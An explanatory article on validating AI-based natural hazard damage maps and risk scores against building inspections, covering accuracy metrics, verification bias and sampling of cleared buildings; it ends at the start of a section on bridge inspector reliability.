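# Checking AI assessments of natural hazard risk against field inspection and engineering judgement

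## What automated hazard assessments produce and what they are checked against

Automated hazard assessment uses software, increasingly machine-learning software, to estimate the damage that earthquakes, storms, floods, fires and landslides will do, or have already done, to particular structures. Before an event, the software ranks buildings, bridges, slopes or power lines by how likely they are to fail, so that an owner or public agency knows where to look first. After an event, it maps the damage, and relief organisations use the map to decide where to send search teams and how much shelter to prepare. Engineers and building inspectors did both jobs on foot long before software did, and they still do, so checking the software usually means comparing its output with a trained person's conclusion about the same structure.

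Specialists divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Hazard is how strong a physical threat may be at a place and how often it may occur, for example how hard the ground may shake or how deep floodwater may stand. Exposure is what the hazard could affect, mainly buildings and the people inside them. Vulnerability is how easily a hazard of a given strength damages a structure. A brick house from 1920 and a modern steel frame next door face the same hazard but differ greatly in vulnerability. An inspector can learn a lot about the vulnerability of both buildings but almost nothing about how hard the ground will shake, so field inspection can check only part of a risk estimate.

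A risk score is a number or class that estimates, before an event, how likely an asset is to be damaged or fail. A damage assessment is a judgement, made after an event, of how badly the asset was damaged. The two can give opposite results for the same asset and both be correct. Cal OES's *Safety Assessment Program Evaluator Manual* (2020), the training text of California's emergency-management office, gives the example of an old unreinforced masonry building that survives an earthquake without a crack. Evaluators may treat it as no less safe than it was before the earthquake. A good risk score would still rank it among the buildings most likely to be damaged in the next one.

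### From a satellite image to a damage map

*HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a damage-mapping platform from Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab whose main method follows the usual steps from input to output. An analyst opens a satellite image taken after the disaster and outlines a few patches as background, intact building or damaged building. HASTE trains a small segmentation model (one that assigns a class to every pixel) on that image alone, then runs it over the whole image. It then overlays building footprints, the mapped outlines of buildings, from open data sets. For each footprint, it divides the number of pixels classed as damaged by the number of usable pixels, so a roof with 120 damaged pixels out of 400 usable ones gets a damaged fraction of 0.30. HASTE repeats the calculation with margins of 10 and 20 metres around the outline, because footprints and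 images rarely line up exactly and rubble spills outwards. It then applies a threshold to the fraction to assign each building a class, and colours the map by class.

One round of labelling, training and review takes an hour or two. After the earthquakes on the Venezuelan coast in June 2026, the lab assessed about 72,000 buildings this way. Cloud hid about 3,000 of them, which the map marks as unknown. The software flagged 8,400 as damaged, or 12% of the visible buildings.

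None of these steps measures whether a building can still carry its load. In *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) note that optical images reliably capture collapsed or washed-away buildings, but that intermediate damage is much harder to grade. Overhead images don't show façades, so they miss the cracks and local deformation that an inspector on the street would notice.

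Outputs also differ between tools, which makes them awkward to compare. Some models classify square crops of an image, while others classify individual pixels or buildings, and the damage classes vary too. xBD, the most widely used data set for training and testing such models, has four classes: no damage, minor, major and destroyed. Analysts at Copernicus, the European Union's rapid mapping service, mark buildings as destroyed, damaged or possibly damaged, and Cioppa and colleagues argue that "possibly damaged" reflects uncertainty more than any physical state. In the BRIGHT data set, a building surrounded by water or mud can count as damaged, so that label can be correct by BRIGHT's definition even if an engineer later finds the building dry inside and structurally sound.

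### From a building's description to a risk score

Risk scores are older than machine learning, and their logic is easy to follow on a paper form. FEMA's *Rapid Visual Screening of Buildings for Potential Seismic Hazards* (2015), known as FEMA P-154, is a handbook that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency commissioned for surveying large numbers of buildings quickly and cheaply. The screener records the number of storeys, the year of construction, the soil type and the structural type. Each structural type has a basic score, which modifiers raise or lower for an irregular shape, for construction before or after key changes in the building code, and for soil. There is a separate form for each level of seismicity, so the score also reflects expected shaking. FEMA summarises the result as a ranking of buildings by their risk of collapse in a major earthquake. Buildings that score below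 a chosen cut-off go forward for detailed evaluation. The procedure has used software for years, including ROVER, a FEMA phone application that calculates the shaking expected at the exact site.

A machine-learning risk score uses much the same data but gets its weights differently. An engineer, Charles Kircher, developed the current FEMA P-154 scores, whereas a learning model fits its weights to records of buildings whose class is already known. For a three-storey building from 1930 on soft soil, where strong shaking is likely, such a model might return 0.8, which the user would see as "unsafe" if the threshold were 0.5. Landslide models work similarly. ITU's *Transformative AI Models for Natural Disaster Management* (2024), a report from the United Nations telecommunications agency, describes algorithms that relate a set of predictors to an inventory of landslides. In both cases the output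 can only be as meaningful as the records. A model fitted to inspectors' classes predicts the class an inspector would assign, which may not predict collapse.

### What inspectors do on site

Field inspection ranges from a brief look from the pavement to a week of testing. FEMA P-154 is at the light end. *Third Edition Update of FEMA P-154* (Lizundia, Durphy and colleagues, 2015) calls it a "sidewalk survey", and it needs little or no access to the interior. UN Myanmar's guidance on adapting the method treats it as the first of three tiers, and a design professional must still examine a building that fails the screening to find out whether it is hazardous. The same FEMA P-154 form is both an inspection and a risk score, so a study that tests software against its results compares one estimate with another.

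After an earthquake in the United States, inspectors follow ATC-20, a procedure published in 1989 by the Applied Technology Council, a Californian engineering body. The council wrote it for volunteer structural engineers and building inspectors, according to its *Placards and Evaluation Forms*. At the end of the visit, the inspector posts a coloured placard on the door. Green ("inspected") means the inspector found no apparent hazard and normal use may continue. Yellow ("restricted use") allows limited occupation or brief entry, and red ("unsafe") keeps people out.

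A rapid evaluation takes 10 to 20 minutes. Using the Applied Technology Council's *ATC-20 Rapid Evaluation Safety Assessment Form*, the inspector checks for collapse, a building off its foundation, a leaning storey, racked walls (walls pushed out of square), loose chimneys and parapets, and ground movement, and records whether the visit covered the interior or only the exterior. A detailed evaluation takes one to four hours and examines the structural system more closely. Inspectors were originally meant to do rapid evaluations first and detailed ones wherever doubt remained. In practice, Cal OES reports, most buildings get only one level of evaluation, and after a large earthquake that is probably the rapid one. Many placards in a city's records are therefore based on a visit of about 15 minutes, and two inspectors at the same building do not always choose the same placard colour.

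A red placard does not mean that a building must be demolished. After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, owners had to demolish only 50 of 350 red-tagged buildings in San Francisco.

Inspectors in other countries record somewhat different things. Italy's AeDES form has six outcomes, from A (usable) to F (unusable because of a danger from outside the building), including one for buildings that need a second look. Turkish teams grade damage as none, slight, moderate, heavy or collapsed, whereas the American placard records a decision about occupancy. Good agreement with Turkish grades is therefore evidence that software can rank damage, but not that it can judge whether people should go home.

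The most thorough inspection is the engineering evaluation, which takes from a day to a week or more. An architect or engineer hired by the owner uses all available data to determine the damage, its cause and how to repair it. FEMA's *Guidelines for Post-Earthquake Repair and Retrofit of Buildings* (2025) trace this work in part to three manuals published in 1998, which gave engineers a framework for estimating how much strength remains in damaged concrete and masonry walls. Few buildings get such an evaluation, so large studies comparing software assessments with inspections can rarely use one.

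Bridge inspection is stricter because US federal law prescribes it. *§ 650.305 Definitions*, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), distinguishes scheduled routine inspections from in-depth inspections, which look up close for defects that routine procedures do not readily reveal, and from damage inspections, which are unscheduled visits after an event. In a "hands-on" inspection, the inspector works within arm's length of the member and may add non-destructive tests. The regulations require this for steel members in tension whose failure could bring down part or all of the bridge. They also define risk as probability combined with consequence, so a score for how likely a bridge is to fail leaves out the consequences of failure.

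### What engineering judgement adds

Someone has to interpret what an inspection finds. Engineering judgement is the conclusion a qualified engineer draws from evidence, experience and mechanics when no calculation or test settles the matter. ATC-20 explicitly relies on this judgement. It allows a green placard only if the building's capacity to carry vertical and sideways loads has not significantly decreased, and Cal OES acknowledges that there is no scale for "significant".

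Much of the judgement concerns load paths, the routes by which weight and sideways force travel down to the ground. If a bridge has load path redundancy, one of its main members can fracture without any part of the bridge collapsing, because the other members take over its load. A crack that is tolerable in a redundant structure can bring down one that lacks redundancy. Inspectors must also infer hidden defects from small signs. The Cal OES manual shows a concrete column at a department store after the 1994 Northridge earthquake. From a distance it seems only to have lost its outer cover, but closer up, bent reinforcing bars and a diagonal crack through the core show that the weight above is pushing the column sideways. The manual advises closing the whole area. The cost of repair is a poor guide to the danger. The SAARC Disaster Management Centre's *ATC 20 Building Safety Evaluation*, a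 set of training slides, contrasts a badly cracked ground slab, which is expensive to repair but nearly harmless, with a few loose parapet bricks over a main entrance, which are cheap to repair but dangerous.

Engineers also have to consider aftershocks and neighbouring structures. A building that survived the main shock gets a red placard if an aftershock could bring it down. After the Baja California earthquake of 2010, inspectors in El Centro found that the footings of a 150-foot water tower had cracked and one of its anchor bolts had snapped. They put red placards on the tower and on two houses and an eight-unit apartment building that it could hit if it fell. The rule of thumb that Cal OES prefers puts the danger zone at one and a half times the height of the unstable structure, here 225 feet. (The Applied Technology Council's *FEMA P-2055 Series of Documents* includes a database of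 collapsed buildings, compiled to give such distances a firmer basis.) Once the city had demolished the tower, inspectors could reconsider the neighbours' placards. A satellite map that showed those homes as undamaged might well have been right about the damage, but it would not have shown the danger from the tower.

### How to read the accuracy figures

Nearly all comparisons between software and inspection start from a table with four cells. In an invented example, a tool has classified 1,000 buildings, of which 100 are unsafe according to the reference standard, meaning whatever is treated as the truth in the comparison.

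| | Reference: unsafe | Reference: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool: unsafe** | 60 correct flags | 90 false alarms |
| **Tool: safe** | 40 false clears | 810 correct clears |

Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 buildings, 100 of which are unsafe, and flags 60 of the unsafe buildings and 90 of the safe ones. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of unsafe buildings that the tool flags, 60 of 100, or 60%. Specificity is the share of safe buildings that it leaves unflagged, 810 of 900, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged buildings that are unsafe, 60 of 150, or 40%. Precision depends heavily on how common unsafe buildings are. If only 10 of the 1,000 buildings were unsafe, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 6%.

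Overall accuracy is the share of all buildings that the tool rates correctly, here 87%. It is the easiest figure to quote but often the least informative, because a tool that rated every building safe would score 90% in the same town while missing every unsafe building.

F1 is twice the product of precision and sensitivity, divided by their sum, which comes to 0.48 here. It leaves out the buildings correctly cleared, so a large number of sound buildings cannot inflate it, but it does not show whether precision or sensitivity is the weaker. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. The tool and the reference agree on 87% of buildings; two raters who assigned "unsafe" at random, at the same rates as these two, would agree on 78%. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, (0.87 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.41. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means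 agreement no better than chance. Kappa can be calculated without treating either side as the truth. Robinson and colleagues cite a value of 0.32 for damage maps of the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, but it compares Microsoft's map with a similar Google model, so on its own it does not show whether either was correct.

All of these figures depend on the threshold between the two classes. With a lower threshold, a tool flags more buildings, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. For tools that output a continuous score, researchers often report the ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, although a responder with twenty inspectors still has to pick one. The ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen damaged building gets a higher score than a randomly chosen intact one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When a damage scale has several grades, the figures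 also depend on how the grades are merged into two classes, because counting minor damage as "destroyed" gives different results from counting it as "intact".

### What "ground truth" refers to

Authors commonly call the reference standard "ground truth", even when nobody visited the site. It can be an inspector's record, the opinion of someone who looked at an image, or the damage a later event caused. The formulas are the same for all three, but the result means something different for each, so a reader has to find out which one a figure is based on before giving it any weight.

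Robinson and colleagues report 86% precision and 80% recall against field observations for the tornado that struck Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023. For Black River, Jamaica, after Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, they report 82% precision and 96% recall against image-derived labels, which are damage classes that people assign from imagery without visiting the site. The Jamaican map may have been much better at finding damage, but the higher recall doesn't establish that, because people reading imagery can miss the same damage as the software. If a house has cracked walls under an intact roof, both will probably classify it as undamaged, and the miss will be counted as a correct result.

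Inspection records avoid that problem but have others. The inspector may have seen only the outside of the building, may have judged whether it was safe to occupy rather than how damaged it was, and may have arrived weeks after the satellite image was taken. In that time an aftershock can damage the building further, or the owner can repair it. The Microsoft lab mapped damage in parts of Toamasina, Madagascar, in February 2026, after Cyclone Gezani, and again in late March. Many buildings classified as damaged in the first run were classified as undamaged in the second, and the lab could not separate the effects of repair and cleanup from inconsistency between the two runs.

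Later damage comes closest to what a risk score is meant to predict, but its timing is unpredictable, and it tests only the structures that the event hits hard enough. If a score gives a building a one-in-ten chance of collapse in a severe earthquake, the building's survival in moderate shaking is very weak evidence about the score. Checking the score would take hundreds of similarly rated buildings in severe earthquakes, to see whether about a tenth collapse. Owners may also have strengthened the worst-rated buildings before the event, which can make sound scores look like false alarms. Someone also has to record the damage, either on site or from an image.

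## Which errors endanger people and how many inspections reveal them

A false clear can leave people living in a building that will collapse in the next aftershock. A false alarm usually does less harm, since it sends an inspector to a sound building or keeps a household out of one for a while. The number of errors of each kind depends on the tool's sensitivity and specificity and on how many buildings are unsafe.

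### A hypothetical town of 10,000 buildings

Suppose an earthquake has left 1,000 of a town's 10,000 buildings unsafe, and a tool classifies all 10,000 with 43% sensitivity and 94% specificity. Robinson and colleagues report that Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder measured these two rates when they checked a satellite damage map at Turkish health facilities.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
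| **Flagged** | 430 | 540 | 970 |
| **Cleared** | 570 | 8,460 | 9,030 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 970 buildings, of which 430 are unsafe, so its precision is 44%. Of the 9,030 buildings it clears, 570 (6.3%) are unsafe, compared with 10% of all buildings. That is a small reduction in risk for a result that residents would probably take as permission to go home.

Overall accuracy is 88.9%, slightly below the 90% a tool would score by flagging nothing. A tool that finds no damage can also score well on real benchmarks. In *Damage-TriageFormer*, Xiao, Ho and colleagues (2026) estimate that a model could score about 75% on the xBD data set by always answering "no damage". Their model, which sorts buildings by type of damage, reaches 82.3% on a test set where 74.6% of the buildings are undamaged. They advise readers to look at the results for each class instead of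 overall accuracy.

The total number of flags can also mislead. The tool flags 970 buildings and 1,000 are unsafe, so the total is only 3% too low, because 540 false alarms nearly offset 570 false clears. That is accurate enough for planning emergency shelter. But if officials used the map to decide which families could go home, the occupants of 570 unsafe buildings would go back.

The next table keeps the tool's sensitivity and specificity fixed and changes only the number of unsafe buildings.

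| Unsafe buildings in 10,000 | Flagged | Precision | Cleared | Unsafe among the cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 637 | 7% | 9,363 | 57 (0.6%) |
| 1,000 | 970 | 44% | 9,030 | 570 (6.3%) |
| 3,000 | 1,710 | 75% | 8,290 | 1,710 (21%) |

Precision rises from 7% to 75% because the base rate of unsafe buildings is higher, although the tool hasn't improved. Precision measured in the worst-hit district is therefore a poor guide to precision on the outskirts. The danger of a false clear also rises. In the worst-hit town, inspectors would find three in four flags correct and might well come to trust the tool, even though one in five of the buildings it cleared would be unsafe.

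### When a building is worth flagging

How cautious a tool should be depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the probability that a particular building is unsafe. If nobody flags it, the expected cost is p × C(false clear). If someone flags it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Flagging is the cheaper choice when

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(false clear)].

If a false clear is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. The formula assumes that correct decisions cause no loss and that flagging an unsafe building prevents the harm. The second assumption is false if no inspector comes.

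In the hypothetical town, the cleared buildings have an average probability of 6.3%, well above 1%. An official who accepted the 99-to-1 ratio, and who knew only which buildings the tool had flagged, should therefore ignore the tool and have every building inspected. If each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 99, the tool's errors total 540 + 570 × 99, or about 57,000, compared with 9,000 for treating every building as suspect.

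The tool's clears are worth acting on only if a false clear is less than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm (8,460 / 570), and its flags only if a false clear is at least 1.3 times as bad (540 / 430). Outside that range, the official would treat every building the same way, whatever the map showed. A false clear doesn't always end in a death, but a ratio below 15 is hard to defend when the error means a family sleeping in an unsafe building through weeks of aftershocks.

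A tool that outputs a score for each building is more useful, because the official can lower the threshold and clear only the buildings with the lowest scores. The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, which means that they match observed frequencies. For example, about 5% of the buildings scored at 0.05 should be unsafe. Many scores aren't probabilities. A damaged fraction of 0.30 from HASTE, for instance, does not mean a 30% chance of being unsafe.

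A high ROC-AUC doesn't guarantee calibration, since it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave the ROC-AUC unchanged, but a 1% threshold would then clear buildings whose real probability was almost 2%. Calibration can also fail when a tool is used in a new place. If a tool is calibrated for a town where 10% of buildings are unsafe and then used in one where only 1% are, a building that rightly scored 10% in the first town should score about 1% in the second, even if it looks identical from above. Training methods can also harm calibration. Xiao and colleagues give extra weight to rare types of damage during training, a common technique that helps a model find such damage but can push the scores for it above its true frequency.

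Inspectors can check calibration by grouping buildings with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share they find unsafe. Xiao and colleagues recommend that future evaluations report calibration and the consequences of different errors. The check takes many visits near a 1% threshold. Among 300 buildings scored at 1%, inspectors should find about three unsafe ones. If the true rate were 2%, they would still find three or fewer about 15% of the time.

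### When false alarms cost lives

Weighting a missed unsafe building 99 times as heavily as a false alarm assumes that a false alarm is little more than a wasted visit. That is reasonable when there are enough inspectors to visit every flagged building. When there are too few, each visit to a safe building delays a visit to an unsafe one.

If the town's inspectors can make only 500 visits in the first few days and choose at random among the 970 flagged buildings, they find about 222 unsafe ones, compared with 50 if they choose at random from the whole town. If someone then lowers the threshold to miss fewer unsafe buildings, raising sensitivity to 80% and cutting specificity to 70%, the tool flags 3,500 buildings, of which 800 are unsafe. The same 500 visits now find only about 114 unsafe buildings, 108 fewer than before, in the days when aftershocks are most frequent. Most of this loss disappears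 if the inspectors also get the scores and start with the highest, because a lower threshold then only adds buildings to the end of the list.

In search and rescue, people can die as a direct result of either error. If a team needs two hours to search a building, 540 false alarms take up 1,080 team-hours, or four and a half days for ten teams working round the clock. People trapped elsewhere may not survive that long. This calculation doesn't estimate deaths, but it shows why a ratio of 99 is too high here. Xiao and colleagues rate a missed collapse as the most serious error. They also note that missing partial structural damage endangers people, while overstating it uses up scarce inspection capacity.

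Decisions about re-entry justify a much higher ratio. A false alarm keeps a household in a shelter or with relatives, which is expensive and miserable, but an inspector can reverse it with one visit. A false clear exposes the household to every aftershock until someone notices the error. If the queue for inspections grows to several weeks, false alarms do more harm, so the ratio should come down.

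In repair planning, both errors mostly waste money and time, since an engineer will normally examine the building before work starts. A budget office may care more about the total than about individual addresses, but it should not simply count the flags to get that total. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating totals from a sample of checked locations. Its guidelines are for satellite maps of land cover, but the statistics also apply to buildings.

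The two errors also affect different people. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, makes this point about lending. The lender sees and loses money on loans that default, while wrongful refusals harm applicants and leave no repayment record. In building inspection, the agency pays for false alarms and has a record of each one. False clears endanger occupants, and the agency has no record of them unless someone inspects the building or it fails. An agency that adjusts its tool using only its own records will therefore tend to reduce false alarms, even if that produces more false clears.

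### What inspecting only flagged buildings hides

If inspectors visit all 970 flagged buildings in the hypothetical town and no others, they find 430 unsafe. The tool flagged every unsafe building they know about, so its apparent sensitivity is 100%, although its true sensitivity is still 43%. Its apparent specificity is 0%, because the inspectors never visited a safe building that the tool had cleared. Of the three figures, they can measure only precision correctly. An agency could truthfully report that inspectors had checked every flag and never found a false clear, because they had not inspected any cleared buildings.

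Medical researchers call this verification bias, and it is common in their field. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, reviewers found it in 31 of 33 diagnostic studies of coronary artery disease. The bias is usually less extreme than in the example above, because doctors check a few patients with normal results.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates verification bias with a hypothetical cancer screening programme. Of 500 patients, 100 have abnormal scans. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan has a sensitivity of 50 out of 55, or 91%.

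Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that scales each group up to its full size. If 50 of 75 patients with abnormal scans have cancer, then about 67 of all 100 do. If 5 of 40 patients with normal scans have it, then about 50 of all 400 do. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

The same correction works for buildings. If inspectors visit all 970 flagged buildings and a random 300 of the cleared ones, they should find about 19 unsafe among the 300. Pooling the visits gives a sensitivity of 96%, because 430 of the 449 unsafe buildings found had been flagged. Scaling the 19 up to all 9,030 cleared buildings gives about 572 unsafe ones and lowers the sensitivity to 43%. Specialists in map accuracy use essentially the same calculation. *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013) weights each sampled location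 by the share of the map that its class covers.

The result is weak because it depends on a small number of false clears. In the cancer example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients with a true ROC-AUC of 0.75. When doctors checked 10% of the patients, mostly those with high scores, the middle 95% of the corrected estimates ran from 0.58, which is barely better than guessing, to 0.86.

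Checking more patients did not necessarily narrow the range of estimates. In one version of the simulation, doctors checked 60% of the patients but almost none with low scores, and the estimates ranged from 0.55 to 0.82. In another, they checked only 10%, spread much more evenly across the scores, and the estimates ranged from 0.68 to 0.82. This is a strong argument for an agency with a fixed number of visits to move some of them from flagged to cleared buildings.

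Flagged and cleared buildings also have to be checked equally well. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity. Suppose engineers enter the flagged buildings but check the cleared ones only against another aerial image, which reveals half of the 570 false clears. The tool's sensitivity would then appear to be 430 out of 715, or 60%.

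The Begg and Greenes correction also assumes that only the tool's result influenced which buildings inspectors visited. In practice, inspectors visit cleared buildings because a resident has reported cracks or they saw signs of a problem from the road. If they visit 40 such buildings and find 12 unsafe, applying that rate to all cleared buildings gives about 2,700 false clears, nearly five times the real number. A team that visited only buildings on open roads might underestimate the number.

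Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which people's earlier decisions determine which outcomes can be seen. D'Amour met it as a graduate student while advising a microlending company. The company had repayment records only for loans its officers had approved, so he could test the software's decisions to refuse those loans, but not its decisions to approve loans the officers had refused. Without further assumptions, such data give only bounds. In the hypothetical town, the 8,990 cleared buildings still unvisited after the 40 visits prompted by complaints could in principle all be safe or all be unsafe, so the tool's sensitivity could be anywhere from 5% to 97%.

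*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out assumptions that allow a single estimate. Among cases with the same recorded characteristics, selection must be as good as random, and every kind of case must have some chance of being selected. Building inspectors can meet both conditions more easily than lenders or courts can, because a short visit is enough to check a cleared building, whereas a lender has to risk a loan to learn whether a refused borrower would have repaid it.

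That advantage mostly disappears for risk scores issued before an event. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how detaining a defendant before trial hides the outcome that a court's risk tool was meant to predict. Similarly, once an owner has demolished a building rated high-risk, no number of inspections can show whether it would have collapsed.

### Sampling the cleared buildings

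The remedy is to list every building the tool has cleared, draw addresses at random, and inspect them regardless of how they look from the street. Olofsson and colleagues say a valid sample requires that every building have a nonzero chance of selection and that this chance be known for each building selected. Visiting only the cleared buildings on an inspector's route meets neither condition.

A small sample can easily give a misleading estimate of sensitivity. In the hypothetical town, where 6.3% of cleared buildings are unsafe, inspectors who visit 50 cleared buildings at random should find about three unsafe ones. There is a 4% chance that they find none, which would put the corrected sensitivity at 100%, and about a 13% chance that they find exactly one, which would put it at 70%.

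A sample of 300 visits gives a more reliable result. If inspectors find the expected 19 unsafe buildings, the 95% confidence interval for the number of false clears runs from about 320 to 820, which puts sensitivity between 34% and 57%. That range is still wide, but it shows that the tool misses a large share of the unsafe buildings. At 20 minutes each, the visits would take 100 hours, plus travel.

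If 300 visits find no unsafe building, some may still remain. The usual shortcut for limiting their possible rate is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If an event never occurs in n cases, its rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For 300 visits the limit is 1%, or about 90 of the 9,030 cleared buildings. The flagging threshold is also 1% when a false clear is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so an official using that ratio would need about 300 clean visits before accepting the tool's clears as a group. Fifty clean visits would leave a limit of 6%, or 4.5% by a different method that Tyukavina and colleagues cite, and both are far above the 1% threshold.

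The rule also assumes that inspectors recognise an unsafe building when they visit one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the same issue for drug trials, where a report of no side effects means little unless someone looked carefully for them. If a quick exterior inspection catches only 70% of unsafe buildings, 300 visits that find none provide about as much evidence as 210 visits that would catch every one, and the limit rises to 1.4%, or roughly 130 buildings.

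Precision depends mainly on the number of buildings inspected, and Tyukavina and colleagues call it a common misconception that the sample must be a certain percentage of the total. A random sample of 300 gives nearly the same precision for 9,030 buildings as for 90,000. When the sample covers a large part of the group, statisticians apply a finite-population correction, which multiplies the variance by (N − n)/N, where N is the size of the group and n the size of the sample. This narrows the confidence interval by less than 2% for 300 out of 9,030 buildings, but halves it for 300 out of 400 schools. If all 300 schools were safe, an official could be 95% confident that at most two of the remaining 100 were unsafe.

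The correction also reduces the number of visits needed for a precise figure. Estimating the town's false-clear rate to within one percentage point would take about 2,270 visits under the standard formula, or about 1,800 after the correction. Few agencies could complete that many visits in the weeks after an earthquake.

HASTE's validation reports use the finite-population correction too. For Black River, Robinson and colleagues estimate 31,000 damaged buildings larger than 50 square metres, with a 95% confidence interval of 26,000 to 37,000. The interval accounts for sampling error, but not for damage that the people labelling the images couldn't see.

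#### Choosing where to send inspectors

Stratified sampling makes better use of a fixed number of visits. Inspectors divide the cleared buildings into groups, or strata, and draw a separate random sample from each, with more visits where they expect more errors or less certainty. Suppose the town's 9,030 cleared buildings include 1,000 old masonry houses, of which 300 are unsafe, and that the other 8,030 buildings include the remaining 270 false clears. A proportional sample of 300 would include only 33 masonry houses. Tyukavina and colleagues give a formula for optimal allocation in which each stratum's sample is proportional to its size times √[p(1 − p)], where p is the share of unsafe buildings in it. The formula assigns 72 visits to the masonry houses and 228 to the rest.

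The estimate of the total is then about as precise as one from 400 visits chosen at random. The inspectors have to weight the results, because each masonry house they visit represents about 14 others like it, while each of the other buildings represents about 35. They also have to guess p in advance, perhaps from a small pilot sample. A poor guess makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Tyukavina and colleagues consider 50 checks per stratum a reasonable minimum, so dividing the town into twenty strata would require at least 1,000 visits.

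They also describe a way to find land cover changes that a map has missed. Because these often lie close to changes the map has detected, analysts treat a strip around the detected changes as a separate stratum. Cleared buildings next to flagged ones could form a similar stratum, although whether false clears concentrate there would depend on the hazard and the tool.

Errors often cluster because they share a cause, such as a type of building whose ground floor fails while its roof stays intact. Suppose 400 of the 570 false clears are in one district with 1,000 cleared buildings. The false-clear rate is then 40% in that district and about 2% elsewhere, so the town-wide figure of 6.3% is far too low for the district and too high for the rest of the town. A random 300 visits would include about 33 in the bad district and find around 13 unsafe buildings there, enough to justify more visits.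 The inspectors would notice the cluster only if they mapped their results instead of just adding them up.

Inspecting ten neighbouring buildings at a time saves travel, but neighbours tend to resemble each other, so the tenth visit adds less information than the first. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.2, then 300 visits in 30 groups of ten give only about as much information as 107 independent visits (300 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.2). If inspectors found no unsafe buildings, the limit would be 2.8%, or about 250 buildings, instead of 90. Olofsson and colleagues cite a more extreme case from European land-cover surveys, in which a block of 10 by 10 kilometres gave no more information than 25 random points. They recommend cluster sampling only where the savings are substantial.

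Inspectors won't reach every building in the sample, because some will be behind blocked roads or too dangerous to approach. These buildings are probably not typical, so replacing them with easier addresses would hide any bias from leaving them out. Suppose inspectors can't reach 40 of the 300 buildings and find 16 unsafe among the other 260. The false-clear rate would be 5.3% if all 40 were safe and 18.7% if all 40 were unsafe. Reporting both figures is more honest than reporting only 16 out of 260, and it shows the agency how much uncertainty it could remove by inspecting the remaining 40.

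### Buildings marked "unknown"

A tool sometimes has too little information to classify a building. In Black River, cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 building footprints, and in Montego Bay, also in Jamaica, it hid 17,000 of 61,000. HASTE marks these buildings as unknown. The risk is that someone later copies only the damaged buildings to a new map, or sorts a spreadsheet into "damaged" and "everything else", which makes the unknown buildings look the same as the cleared ones.

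Suppose cloud covers 2,000 of the hypothetical town's 10,000 buildings, and 200 of these are unsafe, the same proportion as elsewhere. Of the 800 visible unsafe buildings, the tool flags 344 and misses 456. If an official treats the 2,000 unknown buildings as safe, the number of unsafe buildings missed rises to 656, and sensitivity falls from 43% to 34%. A validation study that left out the unknown buildings would still report 43%. The 96% recall that Robinson and colleagues estimated for Black River likewise covers only visible buildings, which were well under half of the total.

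Inspectors should usually visit unknown buildings before cleared ones. In the example, an unknown building still has its original 10% chance of being unsafe, while a cleared one has a 6.3% chance. The real difference could be larger or smaller, because cloud cover isn't random. If cloud covers the hillsides where landslides have done the worst damage, the unknown buildings will be more likely than average to be unsafe.

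An evaluation should therefore report three results (flagged, cleared and unknown) and sample each. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* does this for a breast-cancer test by giving "suspect" results their own row and applying the Begg and Greenes correction to all three rows. Reporting the share of unknowns also stops a developer from improving a tool's apparent accuracy by letting it skip difficult buildings. Xiao and colleagues want future evaluations to report how models abstain on ambiguous cases of roof damage.

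A house built after the footprint map was drawn, or one in an unmapped informal settlement, may be missing from the tool's output entirely, not even listed as "unknown". No sample drawn from that output, however large, can include it. To find such buildings, inspectors have to draw part of their sample by area, choosing streets or small blocks at random and checking every building there.

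## Controlled tests of inspectors, engineers and software on the same structures

Inspectors can find a tool's errors only if they judge the structure correctly themselves. To measure how often they do, researchers need structures whose true condition they already know, or several people who examine the same structure without conferring. Bridges suit such experiments because researchers can hang cracked steel in a test frame and send inspectors one after another to look for the cracks.

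### Forty-nine inspectors on seven bridges

American bridge inspectors have followed national standards since 1971, but nobody comprehensively studied how reliable their work was until the Federal Highway Administration ran a series of trials in the late 1990s. *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (2001) reports the results. Forty-nine inspectors from 25 state agencies inspected seven bridges in Virginia and Pennsylvania, using the same instructions and tools, while observers recorded what they did. In six routine inspections, the inspectors rated the deck, the superstructure (the girders and other members that carry the deck) and the substructure (the piers and abutments) on the national scale from 0 to 9.

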